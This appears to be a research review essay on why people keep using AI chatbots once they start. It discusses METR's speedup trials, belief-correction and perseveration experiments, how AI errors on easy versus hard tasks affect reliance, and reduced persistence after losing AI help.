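These measurements are of older systems. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, including agents that can carry out longer programming tasks by themselves. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

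Neither result is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Others refused to take part. The experiment therefore tends to miss the people and tasks for which developers expect AI to save the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

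This argument depends partly on the developers' expectations being right, and similar expectations were wrong in the original trial. If developers hold back the tasks on which they expect the largest savings, but have no idea where AI really helps, omitting them would not bias the result much. They probably have some idea, given how much the tools had improved. METR's shorter account, in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), describes the newer results as evidence of "material acceleration" but calls the method unreliable.

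Another difficulty is that some developers now start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it runs. They may save a lot of time overall even if each task takes longer from start to finish. How long a task takes with AI is a simple question when the task is doing a sum or finding a synonym, but it has no single answer when people work on several tasks at once.

The programmers in the original trial were wrong about the direction of the effect, as people were about easy tasks in Yu and colleagues' study. With newer tools, programmers may be wrong only about its size. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. That is a much larger speedup than the follow-up trial measured, but the survey covered different people and tasks, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

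### Does correcting people's beliefs change what they do?

If mistaken beliefs about time cause people to keep using AI, correcting those beliefs should change how much they use it. The little direct evidence on this is mostly discouraging.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) ran the largest experiment, reported in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers. They randomly selected some of these workers and showed them experts' assessments of how much time ChatGPT could save in their job tasks. The information changed what these workers believed, and the change lasted at least two weeks, but it had no effect on how much they used ChatGPT in that time.

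Even apart from the experiment, beliefs about time were only weakly related to use. Among workers who had used ChatGPT before and thought it could halve the time for a task, only 36% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Many said they needed training or that their employer restricted its use. These barriers don't exist when a chatbot is on the page, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so beliefs might matter more there.

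The Danish experiment told workers whether experts thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task takes. The experts hadn't measured how long people took with it, so workers weren't told that it had slowed other people down. The experiment therefore also wasn't an attempt to correct the speedup illusion.

Workers who had used ChatGPT thought it could halve their time on 32.6% of their tasks, only slightly more than the 30.6% among workers who had never used it. The gap would probably be larger if using AI strongly reinforced the belief that it saves time, although workers may also stop using it when it disappoints them.

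Experiments on other aids come closer to testing whether correcting a mistake changes what people choose. *Overreliance on inefficient computer-mediated information retrieval is countermanded by strategy advice* (Weis and Kunde, 2023) describes two earlier studies, one by Engeler and Gilbert and one by Weis and Kunde. In both, people solved problems with different strategies, and some received feedback on how well they had done with each. The feedback made their estimates of their own performance much more accurate. But when they could then choose a strategy, they chose no better than people without feedback, and if anything slightly worse.

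This is the most relevant evidence against relying on better calibration alone. It suggests that people may choose a method out of habit or because of how it feels, even when they can correctly say which one works better. But neither study used a chatbot.

Telling people what to do seems to work better. In a 2023 experiment, Weis and Kunde asked people to check equations such as A + 3 = D, which is correct because D comes three letters after A. People could count through the letters, remember the answer from an earlier trial, or move the mouse over a box that revealed it. Looking in the box is slower than remembering. Weis and Kunde advised one group to try memory first, then the box, and to avoid counting. They let the other group choose among the three methods. The advised group looked in the box less often.

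However, the experimenters also told participants that they could use their data only if they tried to follow the instructions. So the advice may have worked because people did as they were told, not because they changed their minds about which method was quicker. Such specific advice is also hard to give about a chatbot, because it saves a minute and a half on one writing task but adds half a minute to a question about colours.

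METR's own employees reported the smallest increase in the value of their work from AI of any group in the 2026 survey. METR suspects that they remembered the illusion from the earlier trial and lowered their estimates, but they also do different work from other respondents. The survey doesn't show that they used AI any less as a result.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people still use a chatbot after learning how long it really takes on short tasks. Yu and colleagues' third study could be adapted to do this. After the exposure tasks, the researchers could show half of the people in each group the average times for similar tasks with and without AI, and then let everyone choose whether to use it. If beliefs about time explain about a third of the carryover, fully correcting them should reduce it by about that much. If the carryover stayed the same even though people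 knew that working alone was faster, mistaken beliefs about time would not be sustaining it.

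## What else could make people keep using AI once they have started?

Mistaken beliefs about time may explain only about a third of the carryover that Yu and colleagues found. At least five other explanations could account for the rest, and they make different predictions about the exposure tasks.

| Why people might keep using AI | Later use after easy tasks with AI, compared with hard ones | Later use after working alone, compared with no exposure tasks |
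|---|---|---|
| It saves them deciding and switching | The same | Lower |
| They have come to think AI is accurate | Higher, if AI makes more mistakes on hard tasks | The same |
| The chatbot is familiar and close at hand | The same | The same |
| The instructions suggested that using AI was welcome | Higher | Lower |
| They have lost confidence in their own ability | Lower | Higher after hard tasks, lower after easy ones |

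### Avoiding the effort of deciding and switching

Choosing a method for every task takes effort, and so does switching methods. People can avoid both by repeating whatever they did last. This perseveration should apply to working alone as much as to using AI, and it should not depend on whether the earlier tasks were hard.

People who can either work in their heads or use an aid often stick to one method. In *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, Weis and Kunde (2023) combined data from seven earlier experiments and found that 54% of participants had used one method on more than 90% of trials. About a third had never switched. Weis and Kunde call any such strong preference "perseveration", even when the preferred method works better for that person. They wanted to know whether the preference would persist if neither method worked better.

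In each of two experiments, 54 people judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. They could rotate one shape in their heads or hold down a key to turn it on the screen. Over nine blocks of trials, the researchers told people which method to use and adjusted the keyboard method to match each person's mental rotation. If someone rotated shapes slowly in their head, the shape on the screen also turned slowly. If they made mistakes, the keyboard sometimes failed and a message said that the image had not loaded. People then chose which method to use for four more blocks.

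In the first experiment, the two methods were equally accurate, but the keyboard was about half a second faster. Twenty-two of the 54 people used one method on at least 90% of the free trials, and 17 of them preferred the keyboard. In the second experiment, the researchers added a half-second delay before the shape began to turn, which removed most of the difference in speed. Fourteen people still had a strong preference, seven for each method. Average keyboard use fell from 63% of trials to 53%.

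Weis and Kunde conclude that people mostly stick to one method because it works better for them, and that wanting to avoid decisions and switches plays little part. Many participants in the second experiment switched often, although earlier work with the same task had found that switching slowed responses by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. If matching the speeds had no effect, a difference as large as 22 against 14 people would still appear about one time in ten. The researchers' own comparison of the two experiments (p = 0.048, one-sided) shows that average keyboard use fell, but not that fewer people stuck to one method. A quarter of participants (14 people) also kept a strong preference when neither method had a clear advantage. Their keyboard use correlated more strongly with which method they thought was faster (0.67) than with which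 one was faster (0.31, which could be chance). This fits the speedup illusion, but the researchers asked about speed only after people had chosen.

Their participants had also practised both methods at length, so they had good information for comparing them. In the AI experiment, nobody practised both. Perseveration may be stronger among people who haven't recently tried the alternative.

Larger switching costs make people more likely to stick with their last choice. In *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences*, Ashby and Teodorescu (2019) had 131 people choose between two options that gave points, 50 times for each of three pairs. Switching was free for some people, while others lost 10 or 20 points each time. People repeated their last choice more often when the fee was higher. In two of the pairs, one option gave more points on average, and the researchers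 examined ten choices near the end of these. When switching was free, everyone who stuck to one option throughout those ten choices had chosen the better one. With fees of 10 and 20 points, 19% and 22% of those who never switched stayed with the worse one. But the fees also stopped some people from switching needlessly, so the share of all participants who always chose the better option rose from 58% with no fee to 74% and 77%.

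In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people could go back to working alone without penalty. A switching delay of a fifth of a second is negligible on a task that takes a minute, so such delays probably explain little of the carryover there. They could matter more in longer work, since someone who takes over a report that a chatbot has half written must first read what it wrote.

### Beliefs about accuracy that spill over between tasks

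People may also carry over an impression of how good the AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied this with 240 people and a simulated AI with prewritten answers. Participants did three kinds of task in random order, with ten trials of each. The AI was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. On every trial, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

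People carried over part of their rating of the AI from one kind of task to the next. Those who ended one task rating the AI 10 points more likely to be right (on a scale from 0 to 100) began the next with a rating about 3 points higher. The estimate from a simpler statistical model was 4.3 points. Some carryover seems reasonable, because all the answers came from what looked like the same system, so its performance on one task is some evidence about another. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict.

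The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted people's starting belief on the next one, but made no further difference once the analysis included their earlier beliefs. So the AI's performance affected the next starting belief only through the impression it made on people. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of the kind of task, because grammar checking always came with the least accurate AI.

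Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the correct change as:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest. *n* is how firmly someone held the starting belief, expressed as a number of earlier answers. The researchers estimated it by asking people how they would react to one correct or one incorrect answer. Suppose someone starts at 60% and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from nine answers. After one correct answer, the belief should rise by 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04, to 64%. Participants' beliefs moved about half as far as they should have under the rule, which would be to about 62% in this example.

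Rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher raised the odds that a person would let it answer by a little under a fifth. By this rough measure, beliefs about accuracy could produce the carryover in the AI experiment, Yu and colleagues' effect of 0.54 in log-odds, only if exposure to AI raised accuracy ratings by about 32 points. Two correct answers in a row would raise the rating of the person in the example by only about 4 points. Even if someone's starting belief carried only as much weight as two answers, their rating would rise by about 10 points, and less than half of that would carry over to a different kind of task.

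The comparison is loose, because deciding whether to let an AI answer a question for you is different from deciding whether to open a chatbot. Still, the gap is so wide that beliefs about accuracy are unlikely to explain most of the carryover.

Their prediction about difficulty is also not entirely clear. If the chatbot made more mistakes on the hard exposure tasks, people should have used it less afterwards. But a correct answer to a hard question may impress people more than a correct answer to 27 + 56, which they expected anyway. Many of Yu and colleagues' participants also had no easy way to tell whether an answer to a hard task was right.

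### Inertia and the open chat window

Some people may keep using AI simply because they were already using it. One participant in Yu and colleagues' study, who used AI on both test tasks, explained, "I was already using the chatbot." Another opened it to find the name of an Olympic gold medallist and used it again on the next task because it "seemed like the easier option" and took little thought. Yu and colleagues group such answers under availability and inertia.

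These explanations are plausible, but people's accounts of their own choices are not very reliable. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-analysis task, and their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. Yu and colleagues also do not say how many participants mentioned inertia.

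Familiarity with the chatbot might explain some of the difference between the groups. People in the AI groups had already learned how the chatbot worked and what it was like to use, while the others would have had to try it for the first time. This advantage should be about the same after hard and easy tasks, and smaller among people who use chatbots every day. Availability alone cannot explain the difference, because everyone had the same chatbot on the page during the test tasks.

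In a stronger form of inertia, people repeat a choice even after it has turned out badly. Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016) tested this with a gambling task in *Inertia and Decision Making*, which Yu and colleagues cite. Forty-five students drew a ball from one of two urns on a screen, then drew again from either urn, and earned 18 cents for each ball of the winning colour. A hidden coin toss decided which urn held more winning balls, so the first ball was a clue. The best strategy was to stay after a win and switch after a loss. Students made the wrong choice 22% of the time when they should have switched, but 10% of the time when they should have stayed.

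The researchers let students choose the first urn in half of the rounds and chose it for them in the other half. After a free choice, students made errors about 15 percentage points more often when they should have switched than when they should have stayed. After a forced choice, the difference was about 10 points. In a second study with different urns, the best move was sometimes to leave an urn that had just paid out, and in those cases inertia appeared only after free choices.

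Yu and colleagues required people to use AI on the exposure tasks. If the urn finding also holds for chatbots, people who choose to use AI may be more likely to use it again than people who have to. The earlier estimate, that hard tasks would raise AI use on the next easy one by about 3 percentage points, assumed that chosen and required use have the same effect. If chosen use has one and a half times the effect, as in the first urn study, the estimate rises to about 5 points. That is still small, and drawing balls from urns is very different from writing a product review.

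### What the instructions suggest

Participants may also have taken the instruction to use AI as a sign that the researchers approved of it. This could matter because some people feel uneasy about using AI in a survey. One participant who avoided AI wrote that using it felt like "cheating".

Everyone knew they could use the chatbot during the test tasks, but the groups may have differed in what use seemed normal. People told to use AI for 27 + 56 could infer that no task is too small for it, while a seven-number sum would suggest only that AI is suitable for long sums. Easy exposure tasks should therefore lead to more AI use on easy test tasks, and Yu and colleagues found a difference in that direction. Easy tasks could also produce this result by making AI people's default. That habit could carry over into everyday life, but an impression of what a researcher wants probably would not.

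The turntable study by Armitage and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that instructions alone have much influence. Children who first had to turn the sheet did not later turn it more than the others when turning was useless. They should have done so if they had taken the instruction as a sign of what the adults wanted. However, the experimenters repeatedly reminded the children that they could choose, and a survey taker alone at a computer may rely more on such signs.

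A small change to the AI experiment would test this explanation. The researchers could show some participants a coin toss that decides how they must do the exposure tasks, and tell them that the result has no bearing on how they should do the later ones. If participants had been taking the instructions as a signal, the carryover should shrink in that group.

### Losing confidence in one's own ability

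People might keep using AI because it has made them doubt that they can manage alone. Lower confidence seems to make people delegate more to AI. When Biswas and colleagues compared people with the same beliefs about the AI's accuracy, those who were 10 points less confident in themselves had about 17% higher odds of letting the AI answer. A participant in Yu and colleagues' study described becoming "anxious and worried" about getting an answer wrong, and said that using AI had helped.

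This could explain the carryover only if using AI lowered people's confidence. Research on web search found the opposite. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people in total. As the New Statesman (2022) describes the research, some participants answered general knowledge questions without the internet, while others could look up the answers on Google. Those who could use Google were more likely to agree with statements such as "I am smart", and they overestimated how well they would do in a quiz without it. Ward's explanation is that searching is so quick and smooth that people forget they have done it and mistake what they found for something they knew.

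If chatbots have the same effect as search, people should become more confident after using one, and so less likely to use it again. This could reduce the carryover without removing it. But the comparison with search may not hold for every task. People who look up a capital city may feel that they half knew it already, but it is harder to feel that way about five sentences they watched a chatbot write.

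In the study by Ma and colleagues, professionals who trusted the AI agent more also felt more confident and engaged in the task, although judges did not rate their work more highly. Everyone used the agent, so the study can't show whether using it raised their confidence. People who are more trusting may also be more confident in general.

After the test tasks, Yu and colleagues asked participants how confident they were. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with about 9% lower odds of having used AI. The belief that working alone was faster had a much stronger relationship with AI use. The researchers do not report whether people who had done the exposure tasks with AI were more or less confident than the others.

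Unlike the rest, this explanation also implies that later AI use should be higher after hard tasks with AI than after easy ones. Few adults would doubt their ability to add 27 and 56 because they had once used a chatbot for it, but someone who has needed help with a long and confusing passage might doubt their ability to read one alone. Yu and colleagues' estimate was in the opposite direction.

### Does any of this last?

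Inertia from one session should fade once the session ends, while changed beliefs about AI could last much longer. A third possibility is a lasting habit, in which people automatically turn to AI in situations where they have often used it before. To detect such a habit, researchers need to measure people's AI use repeatedly over weeks.

None of the studies described so far shows a lasting habit. Suh and colleagues found no measurable rise in dependency over five weeks, and Wang and colleagues measured only an urge to search.

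*Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, a three-wave survey of 589 students and early-career workers who used generative AI, comes closer to answering the question but does not settle it. It distinguishes people who let AI do their core thinking from people who use it to develop their own ideas. Those who let AI do the thinking also tended to say that they deferred to it on what was relevant and what to conclude. The researchers believe that this deference builds up gradually through repeated use, but they measured it only in the second wave, so they could not see whether it grew. It could also be that people who already defer to AI are the ones who let it do their thinking.

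Both ways of using AI brought similar immediate benefits, so if one of them does lead to a harmful habit, people may find the habit hard to notice from their day-to-day experience.

Persistence is also harder to measure than it seems. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare people who have used AI with a group that had a different experience, and follow both groups over time. They reanalysed an experiment in which conversations with an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. The benefit over a neutral conversation was still present two months later. This shows that talking to an AI can have a lasting effect, but the effect was on what people knew, not on how much they used AI.

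The comparison group matters because a gap can close when the AI groups use AI less or when the groups that worked alone use it more. Suppose Yu and colleagues had tested everyone again a week later, and both the AI groups and the groups that worked alone then used AI on 44% of tasks. The carryover would have disappeared because the people who had worked alone had started using AI more, perhaps after trying it at home, even though no one in the AI groups had lost a habit.

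### Which explanations can the data tell apart?

The existing results count most clearly against lost confidence as an explanation, because both the comparison between hard and easy tasks and the evidence from web search suggest the opposite of what it would predict. But this applies only to confidence people lose by using AI, not to confidence they lose by struggling alone.

The results also count slightly against the idea that people keep using whatever method they used before, to avoid having to choose again. If so, people who did the exposure tasks alone should later have used AI less than people who did no exposure tasks, but the two groups used it about equally. However, that comparison is imprecise. Most people probably also begin a survey expecting to do the work themselves, so doing two tasks alone may not strengthen that tendency much.

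Familiarity with the chatbot, a signal in the instructions, and mistaken beliefs about time can each raise AI use after both hard and easy tasks, and the experiment cannot separate them. They differ mainly in whether the increase should be larger after easy tasks, but the comparison between hard and easy tasks is too imprecise to settle that. Beliefs about accuracy also fit the direction of the results, but they seem too weak to produce an effect this large.

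Changing the chatbot between the two parts of the experiment would help separate familiarity with one chatbot from a general belief that AI is fast. If people did the exposure tasks with one chatbot and could then choose to use another with a different name and layout, familiarity with the first would be less useful, but the belief about speed would still apply. Researchers could also check, without new participants, whether people were less confident after doing the exposure tasks with AI by comparing the confidence ratings that Yu and colleagues already collected.

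## How do AI errors on easy and hard tasks change later use?

People are less willing to use AI after seeing it make errors. Several experiments suggest that an error on an easy task should put people off more than an error on a hard one, but the most direct test found no clear difference.

### Why an easy mistake might do more harm

Someone who gets 27 + 56 wrong will probably also get a seven-number sum wrong. People seem to expect the same of machines, although a machine's errors need not follow this pattern.

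The idea comes from research on automated aids for work such as aviation and health care. In two experiments, people looked for targets with an aid that sometimes made mistakes. When the aid made mistakes on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than when it made mistakes only on difficult ones. They were also more willing to report a target, and they performed worse overall. The aid's false alarms had much the same effect as its misses.

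Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of thinking "human projection". In their model, a person's idea of how hard a task is for AI mixes two things:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the person knows exactly what AI finds hard. If λ is 1, the person assumes that AI finds the same things hard as people do. The person then treats each success or failure as evidence of how capable the AI is in general.

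Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. They expect a strong AI to get 99% of easy tasks and 70% of hard tasks right, and a weak one to get 90% and 30% right (these figures are invented). After one error on an easy task, the chance that the AI is strong falls from 50% to 9% (0.01 ÷ 0.11), because a strong AI would almost never make that error. After one error on a hard task, it falls only to 30%. A correct answer raises the chance from 50% to 70% if the task was hard, but only to 52% if it was easy.

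This reasoning fails if how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether the AI can do it. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. Yet the 911 people who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest.

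Participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, then revised their estimate of how likely it was to solve another. The published coefficients imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered this estimate by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

People always re-estimated the chances of success on a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that people may consider a result on one hard problem more informative about another hard problem than a result on an easy one. That would make successes on hard problems look more influential and reduce the extra harm from failures on easy ones. A failure on an easy problem might therefore matter more when the next task is also easy.

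### From beliefs to choices

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether projection affects what people delegate. In one experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems.

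At the end, people chose who would do further problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% chose it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Projection can therefore lead people to use AI too much as well as too little. The AI got a third of the easy problems wrong, but many people still gave it those problems, perhaps because it had done well on the hard ones.

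In a field experiment, 905 current or expectant parents read real answers from a parenting chatbot that had misunderstood the question. Half saw misunderstandings that a person might make, such as answering a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. The others saw stranger ones, comparable to answering that question with a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

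Of the participants who had seen plausible errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over links to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange errors. Only 3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 and 6 people, went on to use the chatbot, so the experiment provides little evidence about actual use. The experiment varied how human the errors seemed, which is related to task difficulty but not the same thing.

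Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a language model's successes and failures. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them, because people misjudge what the models are good at.

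### A direct test with money at stake

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how many errors people saw and how difficult the tasks with errors were. They showed each of 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication.

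The researchers arranged for the tool to fail on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. It failed on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex ones for the others. Before each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and they earned 10 cents for each correct guess. They saw the diagrams in order of rising or falling difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easier to spot. At the end of this phase, they also saw a summary of the results.

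Participants then received sketches of new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. They won 50 cents if they used the tool and it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, not their bid, and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Leaving aside the effort of writing a prompt and any dislike of risk, someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents. Participants didn't see the results of their own prompts until the end, so they couldn't learn from them while bidding.

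| Errors seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

More errors led to lower bids, but the effect was weak. The success rate people had seen fell by 40 percentage points, while the chance of success implied by their bids (last column) fell by only 12. People who had seen just one error bid far less than a 90% success rate would justify. Some may have disliked the risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt.

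Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference of a little over 1 cent before rounding (p = 0.161). The difference was about 2 cents after one error and 1 cent after three or five, although Anthis and colleagues had also expected it to grow when people saw several errors.

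### Do the experiments disagree?

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is not precise enough to establish their suggestion that people in this setting do not mind an AI that fails on easy tasks and succeeds on hard ones. A rough 95% interval for the difference in bids runs from about 1 cent in the unexpected direction to 4 cents in the expected one. Two additional errors reduced bids by 2 or 3 cents, and having the errors on easy tasks could reduce them by as much without the experiment detecting it. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

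The result is also compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's, and both studies could be measuring the same modest effect. An easy failure lowered their participants' estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth about 2.5 cents, which is well within the interval.

The averages could also understate how much people reacted. The main comparison combines bids for all the new diagrams, which ranged from easy to hard. Someone who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones but may bid more for complex ones, and these changes would partly cancel out. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check this by analyzing the bids for simple and complex diagrams separately.

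Differences in how easily people notice errors may explain part of the older findings. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) asked 225 people to judge the accuracy of made-up classifiers that sorted sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time but made their mistakes on sentences of different difficulty. A request for a hood and plenty of pockets clearly describes a jacket, but someone who only says they want a cheap new one could mean either. Mistakes on sentences that people found harder lowered perceived accuracy less.

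Papenmeier and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy sentences would do more harm because they expected people to notice fewer mistakes on hard ones. In the diagram experiment, people saw the outcome of every attempt, so easy errors could not do more harm by being easier to notice. Outside an experiment, people have to spot errors themselves. They will probably notice if a chatbot says that 27 + 56 is 93, but may accept a wrong total for seven numbers. Easy errors could therefore reduce later use more than hard ones, even if people react the same way to every error they notice.

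The visibility of errors can't be the whole explanation, since Dreyfuss and Raux also told people whether each answer was right and still found a difference. Their participants judged maths, where most people have a strong sense of which problems are basic. It may be less obvious that a diagram with three boxes is easier for a drawing tool than one with seven.

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Dreyfuss and Raux measured beliefs in late 2023, and people have since had more time to get used to chatbots that can write an essay but miscount letters. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, by around 10 cents, but people who followed AI more closely did not. This fits the idea that familiarity matters, but the analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small. The reported standard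 error of 2 cents is also surprisingly small, since the comparison of all 577 people had a standard error of more than 1 cent. The analysis may have treated each person's several bids as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Easy errors may also affect people's opinion of AI more than their use of it. Participants rated how useful they expected AI to be before and after the diagram tasks, and easy errors lowered this rating slightly more than hard errors did. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.036 one-sided, about 0.07 two-sided).

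### How often do current models fail on easy questions?

The best current models still make mistakes, though rarely, on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, grouped in sets of four close variants. The tasks included counting mugs in a picture and following simple rules for rearranging text. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. People also made mistakes, answering correctly 90.8% of the time on the quarter of the questions they tried.

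The models score lower when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues counted a set as reliably solved only if a model would answer all four variants correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. If Astra's errors were spread evenly over the questions, it would score only about 70% (0.978 multiplied by itself 16 times). Its errors are therefore concentrated on a few questions. Most people asking it easy questions would see no errors, but someone who asks one of those few might see it fail repeatedly.

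Smaller models fail much more often. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 31% of single attempts wrong, so two people who ask "AI" the same easy question can have very different experiences.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also shows consistent weaknesses in current models. Models do better on text, and the nine highest-ranked models in Kelly and colleagues' test reliably solved 83% to 97% of the text-only sets.

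These rates are probably higher than failure rates on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. This selection matters less for comparing kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, the ones people found easier tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64), so human difficulty was a misleading guide to how models would do. For example, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

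### Studies in which the AI was nearly always right

In most carryover experiments, people saw few or no AI errors. In their second study, Yu and colleagues discarded only 2.3% of the answers people gave with AI as wrong or poor. If bad answers were equally rare in the third study, about one in twenty people in the AI groups would have given one in their two exposure tasks. More may have seen the chatbot make a mistake and corrected it. Still, the rise in later AI use was mostly measured after the AI had helped successfully.

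It is unknown how much of that rise would remain after an error. Anthis and colleagues' results suggest that people keep much of their willingness to use a tool even after it fails half the time, but everyone in their experiment saw at least one error. The first error might reduce willingness more than the next four. Participants also couldn't choose to draw the diagram themselves for the same reward, and people who can easily do a task alone may give up on AI sooner.

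Whether an AI's error was on an easy or a hard task would probably make only a small difference to later use. In the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, rating an AI 10 points more accurate raised the odds of using it by a little under a fifth, so the 5-point difference in rated accuracy between easy and hard failures would change the odds by less than a tenth. Yu and colleagues would have needed more than 10,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. This estimate is rough because it combines beliefs about maths problems with choices about other tasks.

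Yu and colleagues found that people who had done hard tasks with AI used it slightly less afterwards. The research above makes this more puzzling, because if a success on a hard problem impresses people more than a success on an easy one, they should have used AI more. One likely reason is that people already expect AI to get easy questions right, so a better opinion of its ability gave them little extra reason to use it on the easy test tasks.

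## What happens to effort and persistence when the AI is taken away?

People who lose a chatbot after using it for about ten minutes solve somewhat fewer problems than people who never had it, and they may also give up more easily. This is closer to dependence than anything the carryover experiments measured, because participants in those experiments still had the chatbot. No experiment so far shows whether help on hard tasks or easy ones does more harm.

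### Solving fractions after losing a chatbot

The main evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems and then three test problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed GPT-5, and everyone did the test problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

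People who had used AI solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 73% and skipped 11%.

This comparison has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. That removed people who couldn't do fractions from the group working alone, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 25% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of those with AI. If the AI group had also lost 25%, it would have lost about 42 more people. If those 42 had solved none of the test problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 74%, leaving no gap. That is the extreme case, but it means we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap AI caused.

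The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by excluding people based on three easy problems they did before the AI appeared. People working alone also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples they had already seen, and they lost it before the test. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank to 6 percentage points (p = 0.02), or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

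The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question gave two short texts and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. Both differences were significant.

| Test problems | Solved after AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after AI | Skipped after working alone |
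|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

### Less practice or less persistence?

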